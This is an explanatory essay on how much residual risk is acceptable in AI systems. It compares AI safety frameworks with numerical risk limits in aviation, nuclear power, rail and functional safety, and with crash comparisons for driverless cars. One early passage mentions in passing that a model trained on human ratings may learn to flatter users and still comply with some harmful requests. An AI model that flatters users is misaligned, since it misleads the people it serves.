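# How much risk is acceptable in an AI system, and why there is no agreed benchmark

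## Residual risk, acceptable risk and two meanings of "benchmark"

In safety engineering, residual risk is the risk that remains in a product after its makers have applied their safeguards. Some risk nearly always remains, so somebody has to decide whether it is low enough for people to use the product. With artificial intelligence (AI), the company that developed the system usually decides. Even after the company has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around it, tested it and repaired the faults that came up, the system still goes wrong now and then. The company can release it anyway, restrict who may use it, spend more on safeguards or hold it back.

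Safety engineers call the person who makes this choice the risk owner. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe enough, illustrates the choice with a model trained on people's ratings of its answers. This training makes the model less likely to comply with harmful requests, but it still complies with some, and it may also learn to flatter its users. The developer adds a second kind of training to deal with the harmful requests. The risk owner may then decide to accept the flattery. Judging that decision means asking how much harm the flattery does and, separately, how much harm of that kind anyone ought to permit.

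Lawmakers also rely on a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, examined the European Commission's 2021 draft of that law. On his reading, a high-risk system that met all the specific requirements would still carry some risk, and Article 9 was meant to make providers identify that risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. There is not yet any agreement on what that level is for AI.

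### The basic terms, in an invented example

The definitions come mostly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the severity of the harm, which is how bad it is, with its likelihood, which is the chance that it happens. Likelihood depends on exposure (the number of occasions on which people meet the hazard and could be harmed), how often something then goes wrong, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage.

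Suppose a company offers an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about medicine doses. All the figures here are invented. Patients ask two million questions a year, which is the exposure. One answer in 10,000 gives a dangerously wrong dose, so the assistant gives 200 such answers a year. The patient or a pharmacist notices nine out of ten of these errors. In the other cases, the patient takes the dose and ends up in hospital, which makes 20 admissions a year. The company then adds a filter that catches four out of five dangerous answers. Forty a year still get through, and four patients go to hospital. The residual risk is therefore two hospital admissions per million questions.

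This arithmetic doesn't show whether two per million is low enough. To decide that, the company needs a risk acceptance criterion, which is any rule, numerical or not, for deciding whether a residual risk is acceptable. A risk threshold is a criterion that states the highest permitted likelihood of a harm of a given severity. The table applies three invented thresholds to the assistant, first at its present use and then after its use has tripled.

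| Invented threshold | Two million questions a year (4 admissions) | Six million questions a year (12 admissions) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 admission per million questions | Too high | Too high |
| At most 5 admissions per million questions | Low enough | Low enough |
| At most 5 admissions a year | Low enough | Too high |

Under the first threshold, the company would have to build a filter that catches nine in ten dangerous answers before releasing the assistant. Under the second, it could release the assistant as it is. The third differs from the second only in its unit, but the company could breach it just by gaining customers. Severity also matters, because most people would want a far stricter limit on deaths than on short hospital stays. If one admission in 50 ended in death, the assistant would cause about one death every twelve years at its present use.

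The example is also simpler than real life, because every figure in it is known. *Risk Management* (2022), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of ISO's risk vocabulary, notes under its definition of residual risk that this can include risk nobody has identified. The assistant might, for instance, give the correct dose for each of two medicines that are dangerous together, when nobody had thought to check the combination. The resulting admissions would be part of the residual risk but missing from the company's estimate of it.

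### A test that scores a model, and a level for judging risk

Discussions of AI risk often confuse two meanings of "benchmark". In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts used to score a model's behaviour. When that behaviour is safety-related, "safety test" is a clearer name. Elsewhere, "benchmark" usually means a reference level for judging a measurement. In this second sense, a risk benchmark is an agreed risk threshold, together with its unit, its scope and the evidence a developer needs to show that a system meets it.

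AI researchers have built many safety tests, but they have no agreed risk benchmark. Other industries have numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares current practice in AI with US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

A high score on a safety test doesn't show that a system's risk is acceptable, though people can easily read it that way. If the dosing assistant answers 97% of the test questions safely and a rival product answers 95%, the company has some reason to think its assistant is better. But the scores don't measure how many patients will act on a wrong answer or how ill they will become, and the company still has no limit with which to compare two admissions per million.

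Some writers use "benchmark" to mean the performance of the people who now do the job. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, criticises using doctors' past performance as the main benchmark for medical AI, because a record from one setting may be a poor guide to new or unforeseen situations. Doctors' performance is at least a reference level, so this usage is closer to the second meaning. To turn it into a risk benchmark, someone would still have to decide which errors count, over what exposure to measure them, and whether the AI system must match the doctors or beat them.

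### Acceptable to whom, and on whose authority

Accepted risk is risk that people put up with, while acceptable risk is risk that there is good reason to permit. The official ISO/IEC definitions blur the two by defining tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society" and treating "acceptable" as a synonym. A patient may consult the dosing assistant at midnight because the pharmacy has closed and nobody has told her about the four admissions a year. She has accepted the risk only in a thin sense, and her use of the assistant is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable. Habli treats acceptability as a social matter, and asks to whom a risk is acceptable and given what other considerations. He concludes that the people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part in the decision.

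An organisation's risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that it is willing to pursue or retain. The company behind the dosing assistant sets its appetite according to its own objectives, although the patients are the ones who may need hospital treatment. A regulator's threshold binds every company in the industry, whatever its appetite. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of task) falls somewhere in between. According to *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' safety policies, companies that sign the code undertake to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. Each company chooses the level of its own thresholds.

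A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a decision, such as the ability to give real help to someone who is trying to make a biological weapon. It is used as a proxy for risk but doesn't specify how often harm would follow. A capability threshold may also be labelled a "risk threshold". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy whose "risk thresholds" depend on how far a model would help someone carry out a threat scenario and include no likelihood of harm.

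A forum post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, argues that a company that picks a capability threshold has also picked a numerical risk tolerance, whether or not it realises this. In the post's example, two people who disagree about whether safeguards are strong enough for a given level of ability soon end up arguing about how likely a particular threat is to kill more than a million people. This seems right, since any threshold allows some risk. But outsiders cannot check or dispute a tolerance that nobody has written down, and two companies with the same capability threshold may have quite different tolerances in mind.

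### What "innovative" adds

An innovative system, as meant here, has no operating record and no close predecessor. Engineers routinely rely on both. ISO/IEC allow a manufacturer to evaluate a risk by comparison with similar products, and they expect designers to foresee misuse partly from users' collective experience. The maker of a new kettle can learn from how people have scalded themselves with earlier ones. For the dosing assistant, somebody had to assume that nine in ten wrong answers would be noticed in time, and on the day of release that assumption could be little better than a guess.

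Habli points out that developers of general-purpose AI often avoid stating a definite purpose for it, which makes it hard to estimate how likely harm is. A company that applies such a model to a particular job may know the job well but have too little access to the model and its training data to make the estimate itself.

Innovation in this sense is a matter of degree, and it decreases with use. After two years of use, the dosing assistant would have a record of several million questions, if somebody had kept track of the admissions. If the company then replaced the underlying model, part of that record would lose its value.

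### Where the standard process runs out

Risk managers in many industries follow much the same steps. Ziosi and colleagues take their version from the international standard ISO 31000 and examine how each step applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They find open problems at every step, so the right-hand column of the table below describes work in progress.

| Step | What it involves | What exists for frontier AI |
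|---|---|---|
| Risk planning | Setting the scope, the objectives and the criteria, including how much risk is acceptable | Guidance on scope and objectives; criteria that rest mostly on capability thresholds |
| Risk identification | Finding the sources of harm, the events and their consequences | Published lists of risks; a similar set of risk areas across companies |
| Risk analysis | Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is | Model evaluations, some outside assessments, early attempts at estimating harm |
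| Risk evaluation | Comparing the estimate with the criteria | Comparison of a model's abilities with the developer's own capability thresholds |
| Risk mitigation | Reducing the risk until it is acceptable | Filtered training data, safety training, monitoring and filters of uncertain durability |

Risk evaluation, the fourth step, lacks this content because developers did not supply it in the first step. Evaluation means comparing an estimate with a criterion, and in established safety work the criterion refers to the likelihood and severity of harm. Frontier AI developers instead compare a model's abilities with ability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because they are not tied to a concrete accident. They also find that companies apply the thresholds differently. Some stop development or withhold a release when a model reaches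 a threshold, while others add stricter safeguards at each one.

Without an agreed level of acceptable risk, developers also have no agreed point at which to stop mitigating. They are supposed to repeat analysis, evaluation and mitigation until the risk is acceptable. But one company may stop when its budget runs out and another when a competitor releases a model, and both can describe the remaining risk as acceptable.

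The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reached a similar finding by reading the companies' own policies. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reports that none of them states the level of residual risk the company considers acceptable or sets out a plan for putting numbers on its estimates. MIRI is sharply critical of the leading AI companies and was reading earlier versions of their policies, but the recent review by Ziosi and colleagues, which does not argue against the companies, describes much the same practice.

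Standards written for AI do not supply the missing benchmark. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that compares such standards with company policies, attributes part of the problem to timing, since the standards predate general-purpose AI and are updated less often than company policies. The memo and the 2026 review are not independent sources, because several of the review's authors belong to the same institute. The broader ISO/IEC guide covers any product, but it gives only general considerations for setting a tolerable level of risk, such as cost and society's values, and leaves the risk assessment to the manufacturer or the committee that drafts the product's standard.

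AI developers lack both a limit on acceptable risk and trustworthy estimates to compare with it. Ziosi and colleagues sort their open problems by type, and they class the question of how to tie acceptance criteria to harm as a mismatch between AI practice and established risk management. They class the question of how to build sufficiently complete models of AI risk as a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Trustworthy estimates alone would not supply a limit, since the company in the invented example knew its residual risk exactly and still could not tell whether to release the assistant.

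Even with a limit for each kind of harm, someone would still have to decide whether the model as a whole is acceptable. A frontier model may raise the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, discrimination and large-scale manipulation, and these harms have no common unit. Established risk management includes methods for combining separate risks into an overall judgement, and sometimes allows a higher risk in one place in return for an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. AI companies mostly judge each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

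## How aviation, nuclear power and rail arrived at numerical limits

Several older industries have numerical risk limits that AI lacks. Their regulators mostly began with a risk people already faced, such as the accident rate of existing airliners or the ordinary death rate, and allowed a new technology a small share of it. The arithmetic is short, but it took much longer to decide what to count, how large the share should be and what evidence would show that a design met the limit.

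### Aviation: one in a billion flight-hours

The aviation limit goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes this history in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft manufacturers. British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems, rather than the crew or the weather, caused 10% of these accidents. Concorde's systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight-hours.

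That target covered the whole aircraft, so nobody could tell whether a design met it without assessing all the systems, as Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities noted in *AMJ 25.1309*, their counterpart to the American guidance. To avoid this problem, the British regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, which are dangerous states that one or more faults can produce, such as the loss of all flight controls. They gave each condition an equal share of the target.

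| Step | Probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 1 in 1 million |
| Severe accidents from aircraft systems (10%) | 1 in 10 million |
| Each of 100 catastrophic failure conditions | 1 in 1 billion |

The last step depends on the assumption that a design has about 100 failure conditions. A design with 300, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended accident rate. Even 100 conditions at the limit can add up to several accidents across a fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million flight-hours. Any single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, but 100 of them together would produce about nine catastrophic failures. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

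The limits allow less severe failures to happen more often. They are orders of magnitude, and manufacturers don't have to prove by calculation that they meet the limit for minor failures.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
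| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

No test programme could check the strictest limit directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead work out which combinations of faults would cause the catastrophe and calculate its probability from the parts' failure rates. The result can be far too low if faults assumed to be independent share a cause. Suppose two control channels each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight (again, invented figures). If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if one failure in fifty has a cause that disables both channels, such as a fire or a shared design error, the chance rises to about 1 in 5 million, 200 times the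 limit.

For this reason the FAA does not accept the number alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable. A calculated probability below one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The agency has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under these combined rules have proved acceptably safe in service. That record supports the method as a whole, but it can't show how much of the safety came from the number.

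The European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to extend the limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. However, the assumption of a hundred failure conditions described a typical large aircraft. The same limit would permit a different total risk in an aircraft with many more or many fewer failure conditions.

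### US nuclear power: a thousandth of the risks people already run

US law has required "adequate protection" from nuclear hazards since 1954, but Congress left the regulator to decide what this meant. At first nobody could estimate the probability of a reactor accident, so regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), acknowledges that regulators did not directly address how safe was safe enough. They also put no figure on the residual risk they were implicitly accepting.

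The Reactor Safety Study introduced probabilistic risk assessment in 1975. This method breaks accidents into chains of events and gives each event a probability. Four years later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within two months, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had recommended numerical safety goals.

The proposals that followed differed widely. The committee wanted to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, suggested that a plant should add no more than 1 in 100,000 to anyone's yearly risk of death. Two engineers at the reactor company General Atomics offered a choice of two limits on eventual cancer deaths, 100 or 0.1, for accidents with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor. Better data could not have closed this thousandfold gap,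 because the limits reflected different policies.

The Commission held two workshops, published a draft in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final goals in August 1986. It began with two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. It then chose 0.1% as its measure of an insignificant addition:

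- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. In current guidance this is 5 in 10 million a year, which implies a background risk of 5 in 10,000.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. In current guidance this is 2 in a million a year, which implies a background risk of 2 in 1,000.

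The Commission thought that 0.1% was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern about it, but added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. It took the background risks from statistics and chose the 0.1% share by judgement. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, most of whom would receive little radiation in an accident. The change to ten miles limited the average to the people who would be most exposed.

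### Plant-level targets and their limits

To check the health goals directly, an analyst has to trace an accident from the first fault through the release of radiation to deaths outside the plant, and the later steps are especially uncertain. The NRC therefore uses two simpler targets. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large release of radiation before people nearby have time to evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 years.

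These figures are consistent if the containment building fails early in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents. To meet the goal for prompt deaths, a large early release must also have no more than a 1 in 20 chance of killing an average person within a mile, since 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 20 gives 5 in 10 million. The NRC staff based the release target on existing risk assessments. With this target, a regulator can examine the reactor without modelling the surrounding population each time.

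A stand-in may also be much stricter or looser than the goal it represents. In 1986 the Commission proposed that a "large release" happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term precisely. Its staff spent several years trying to define it. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the Commission let them stop working on one.

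Critics have also doubted the estimates that regulators compare with these targets. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a frequent critic of nuclear regulation, points to the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which share a design and an owner. An accident at Watts Bar was first calculated to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, but some recalculation reduced the ratio to two. If a revised analysis can change the ratio this much, a plant that appears to meet a target by a factor of two or three may actually miss it.

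The NRC partly allows for this by treating the goals as one consideration among several. In 1990 the Commission decided that uncertainties were still too great for it to use numerical risk objectives as licensing requirements. Plants must comply with detailed regulations, and the goals help the agency judge whether those regulations are adequate. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of high-risk industries, describes the core-damage figure as something operators must demonstrate, but the agency's own history contradicts this. In 2024 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, was still seeking consensus on the basis for risk measures in the rules for new reactor designs.

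### The UK's three bands and ALARP

British regulators use numbers to mark the range of risk within which the law requires a further judgement about cost. The principle behind that judgement comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer could omit a precaution only if the sacrifice required was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Parliament made "reasonably practicable" the general test in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

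The numerical limits came from nuclear power. After a long public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, the inquiry's inspector recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish its view of tolerable risk. The HSE did so in 1988 and extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Band | Yearly risk of death for an individual | What the operator must do |
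|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk at this level |

The limit for workers reflects the most dangerous ordinary occupations. The limit for the public is ten times stricter, because people near an industrial site have usually not chosen its risks. In the British sense, a "tolerable" risk is one that people may have to live with for the sake of some benefit, provided that somebody keeps trying to reduce it. This is weaker than the sense in the ISO/IEC definitions, where "tolerable" means the same as "acceptable".

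Risks in the middle band must be made "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means a company must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose 50 workers in a factory each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, and a new interlock would halve that risk for 20 years. The interlock would prevent 0.05 deaths on average, a benefit of £100,000 if the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the factory could refuse to buy the interlock for £150,000. Under ALARP it would probably have to buy it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. It could still refuse if the interlock cost £5 million.

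Neither the courts nor the HSE have fixed a ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, so ALARP leaves room for argument. Behrens and Özcan note that in the nuclear industry the regulator judges each site individually, from a safety case in which the operator sets out the hazards and justifies not reducing them further. Judging sites individually makes good use of local knowledge but gives outsiders less to check than a single number would. Under ALARP, meeting the upper limit is never enough by itself, because an operator who could cheaply halve a risk must do so even if the risk is already well inside the tolerable band.

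### Rail: the existing railway and the death rate of children

Railway engineers often have a similar system already in operation to compare with a new one, which Concorde's designers did not. The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126, first published in 1999, describes GAMAB alongside ALARP and a third principle, MEM.

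The word "overall" means that a new system can pass even if one kind of risk increases, as long as the total does not. In an invented example, an existing metro line causes two deaths per 100 million journeys, 1.5 from falls onto the track and 0.5 from collisions. A new driverless line with platform doors would cause 0.3 deaths from falls and 0.9 from collisions. Deaths from collisions nearly double, but the new line passes because the total drops to 1.2.

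With GAMAB, nobody has to decide from first principles how many deaths a railway may cause. The standard also becomes stricter over time if each new system becomes the reference for the next. But GAMAB cannot be applied where there is no equivalent system, and it assumes that the existing level of safety was acceptable. It also requires accident records for the old system that are detailed enough to compare with estimates for the new one.

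Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) sets a limit without comparing a new system to an earlier railway. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group in developed countries, that of children between 5 and 15, which EN 50126 puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system should not noticeably increase this rate. The standard assumes that a person may be exposed to about 20 such systems and allows each to increase the rate by 5%, which gives a limit of 1 death per 100,000 people per year.

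MEM divides a total among 20 systems, much as aviation regulators divided theirs among a hundred failure conditions, and both numbers were assumed rather than counted. But MEM limits the risk to a person, whereas the aviation rule limits the failures of a machine. To apply MEM to a signalling system, an engineer still has to estimate how often people travel, how often the signals fail dangerously and how many of those failures kill someone.

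### From a tolerable risk to a failure rate

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that turns a tolerable level of risk into a reliability requirement for equipment such as signals, emergency shutdown valves and machine guards. Under its general standard, IEC 61508, which the IEC first published between 1998 and 2000, engineers compare the tolerable risk with the risk that would exist without the equipment. The ratio determines how reliable the equipment has to be.

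In a hypothetical chemical plant, pressure rises dangerously once every ten years. Without protection, each event would have a one in five chance of killing an operator, so the risk would be 0.02 deaths a year. If the tolerable risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, the plant needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000. An automatic shutdown system could achieve this alone if it failed no more than once in every 2,000 times it was needed.

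IEC 61508 groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels. For equipment that acts only occasionally, these are:

| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The shutdown system therefore needs level 3. If the plant also has an independent relief valve that works nine times out of ten, the shutdown system can be allowed to fail once in 200 demands, so level 2 is enough. Equipment that works continuously has a separate scale, measured in dangerous failures per hour. Its strictest level is between one failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion hours.

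Meeting a safety integrity level doesn't show that the original limit was a good one. If the company had chosen a tolerable risk ten times higher, it could have bought a less reliable system and still complied. The levels also mean something different for software, which doesn't wear out at random as a valve does. A programming error may remain harmless for years and then appear every time a particular situation arises. IEC 61508 therefore deals with such errors mainly by requiring stricter methods of design, review and testing at higher levels. Aviation regulators do much the same because, according to the FAA, an advisory group warned in 1998 that techniques for simpler equipment might not adequately cover highly integrated electronic systems.

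### Medical devices: a mature industry without a number

A long-established industry can also operate without a common limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite ISO 14971, which covers medical devices, as an example of a risk management standard for a particular class of products. It requires each manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. If a residual risk fails those criteria and further reduction is impracticable, the manufacturer may still argue that the medical benefits outweigh it.

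One reason is that the products vary so much. The standard covers thermometers as well as implanted defibrillators. A 1 in 1,000 chance of death would be unacceptable for a thermometer, but a patient who would otherwise probably die within the year might reasonably accept it from an implant. The person who bears the risk also receives the benefit, unlike a family living beside a nuclear plant. Any single limit strict enough to protect people from bad thermometers would also keep useful implants from the patients who need them.

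Even without a common numerical limit, regulators can refuse a device after reviewing its risks and benefits. But the lack of a limit makes their decisions harder to predict, and two manufacturers may defend different levels of risk for similar products.

### What came before the numbers

The industries took different routes, and most of them had a regulator, a method or a record of operation before they had a limit.

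| Limit | What came first | When the limit arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Accident experience with earlier aircraft; a regulator that certified designs | 1960s for Concorde; FAA guidance in 1982 |
| US nuclear power | A legal duty (1954); a method of risk assessment (1975); an accident (1979) | 1986 |
| UK bands | A court ruling (1949); a general safety law (1974); a public inquiry | 1988 for nuclear power; 2001 for all industries |
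| European rail | Existing railways; mortality statistics; national principles | 1999, in a common standard |
| Safety integrity levels | Data on failures of parts; tolerable-risk targets from elsewhere | 1998–2000 |

Behrens and Özcan observe that high-risk industries often introduced thresholds late and only after a conspicuous accident. They cite US federal dams, for which Congress passed a safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Nuclear power fits this pattern only in part. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a limit on the frequency of radioactive releases, and in 1973 American regulatory staff suggested a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years. Engineers therefore had candidate limits and a method for estimating risk before Three Mile Island, and the accident gave the government a reason to choose a limit.

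### The conditions that made numerical limits possible

These limits depended on six conditions. Where a condition was missing, regulators often left that part of the risk outside the limit.

These technologies have fixed uses. Manufacturers analyse an airliner within the operating conditions in its flight manual, and a power reactor generates electricity at one site. The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rule because evacuations vary so much that nobody can determine how likely a failure is to matter. It instead requires particular design features or reliability tests.

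Exposure could be counted in units that everybody accepted. Airlines log flight-hours, and reactor-years can be counted from a calendar. Regulators could therefore compare rates between designs and see whether they were rising.

All three industries also had a reference system, although it did not have to be a similar machine. French railway engineers used an existing railway, British aviation regulators used the accident rate at the time, and the NRC used the ordinary risks of accident and cancer. Each reference provided a numerical level of risk that people already lived with, so regulators only had to argue about how much to add or subtract.

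These limits apply to harms that could be measured, in most cases deaths. In 2000 the NRC staff considered a goal for land contamination, a major consequence of the Chernobyl accident, but advised against it because they could not predict the contamination well enough. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the agency reconsidered economic damage and decided to update its cost-benefit guidance without adding a safety goal. Its numerical health goals therefore don't cover the loss of a region's farmland.

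These industries could produce evidence that they met a numerical limit. Even for events too rare to test, engineers could combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and circuits into an estimate for the whole system. They had no such rates for deliberate attacks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission excluded sabotage from its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, but it insisted that it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low.

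Finally, the agencies that set the limits were entitled to do so. The NRC could not have calculated that it should choose 0.1% over 1%, and the HSE could not have calculated that workers should be allowed to run ten times the risk of the public. Congress and Parliament had given these agencies the job of protecting people, and both agencies published their reasoning. People who thought a limit too lax or too strict knew what it was and whom to ask to change it.

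## Where new and general-purpose AI systems fail those conditions

Three of the conditions behind the older industries' limits are particularly hard for AI systems to meet: a fixed use, countable exposure, and a reference system. Automated vehicles come closest to meeting all three, so they best show how a risk benchmark for AI might work.

### Automated vehicles and positive risk balance

A driverless taxi does one job, and its developer limits where and when it operates. The developer might restrict it to certain streets of one city when there is no snow. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. The company can count the miles its vehicles drive, and human drivers use the same streets.

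These features allow a criterion called positive risk balance, under which an automated vehicle should cause less harm than a comparable vehicle with a human driver. It resembles the railway principle GAMAB, but the comparison is with human drivers instead of the existing railway. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, trace the term to a 2017 German government ethics commission. They note that people usually state the criterion in terms of deaths, but think a fuller version should also cover injuries and how risk is distributed among road users.

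Driverless cars' crash risk can be measured per mile driven. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared driverless cars run by Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, with human drivers in the same four urban areas. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in the small number of crashes, runs from 60% to 75% lower.

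This result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. US regulators required Waymo to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore judged from each incident's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. If they had counted all 372 driverless incidents left after their other exclusions, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

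Waymo's own researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. The most recent covered 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now applies the same method to 271 million miles on its Safety Impact page. The table shows these company figures beside the institute's. Both comparisons leave out freeways.

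| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271 million, to June 2026 |
| Human baseline | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | Police-reported crashes, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives and raised to allow for unreported ones |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
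| Difference | 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%) | 82% lower |

The percentages agree closely, but the rates differ by a factor of more than two. If a regulator allowed at most 0.5 injury crashes per million miles (an invented limit), Waymo would pass by the institute's count and fail by its own. If the limit were half the human rate, Waymo would pass by either count. A relative limit is therefore easier to apply here, as long as Waymo's rate and the human rate are calculated by the same method.

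Neither comparison establishes whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about one fatal crash, so having none is only weak evidence that its cars are safer. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Even the company with the best data has therefore not proven a positive risk balance in its usual form.

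### Which driver, which roads and whose risk

Average human driving includes driving while drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept this average as a legitimate baseline, but warn that beating it doesn't make a vehicle "safe". Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that United Nations and European Union rules use a stricter baseline, a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle.

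Some changes of baseline make little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the newest ones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Crash reports may mention alcohol, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven.

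A crash baseline depends heavily on which roads it covers. The institute's baseline for San Francisco is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71, partly because the institute includes Oakland and other surrounding areas and Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars operate. Good results in one place are also weak evidence about another company's vehicles. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Positive risk balance can therefore be clear grounds for rejecting a system, as well as a basis for approving one.

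The risk to people outside the car could still be higher even if the total is lower. The institute's study can't rule this out, because it contains only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Its interval for cyclists runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate. Waymo's larger data set is more reassuring. It includes 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the human baseline, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

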